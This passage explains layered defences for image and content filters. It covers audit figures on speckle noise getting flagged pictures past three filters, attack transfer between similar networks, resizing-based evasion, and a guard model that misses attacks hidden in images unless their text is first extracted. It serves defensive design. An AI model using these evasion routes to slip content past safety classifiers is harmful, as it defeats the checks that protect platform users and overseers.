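In their audit, speckle noise got between 30 and 46 percent of flagged pictures past each of the three filters. About 4 percent would get past all three if the filters failed independently, and about 30 percent if they failed on the same pictures. Heavy noise obscures detail for all three filters, so the true figure is probably well above 4 percent.

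Combining filters also increases false alarms. If three filters each wrongly flag 0.5 percent of harmless images, mostly different ones, and the site blocks anything that any of them flags, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.5 percent. On the imaginary site, adding two filters would cause the 9,900 extra false alarms.

Using filters with different designs gives some protection against transferred noise, since attacks transfer best between networks of the same design. But two classifiers that receive pictures from the same resizing software can both miss a forbidden picture that looks harmless once the software shrinks it.

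A layer may also depend on another to work. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a text-only guard caught none of the attacks hidden in images, but caught 67 to 90 percent of them once another component had extracted the text. If an attacker prevents the extraction, the guard has no text to check.

Layers of defence share fewer weaknesses when they use different evidence. Facebook's checks on accounts and posting behaviour do not depend on the picture, so a perturbation can't affect them. Comparing the figures and words on a cheque is a weaker check because both are in the same image, and an attacker can alter both. Some banks also let business customers send a list of the cheques they have written. If a cheque is listed at $401, the bank can reject a reading of $701, even if the software gives that reading a high confidence score.
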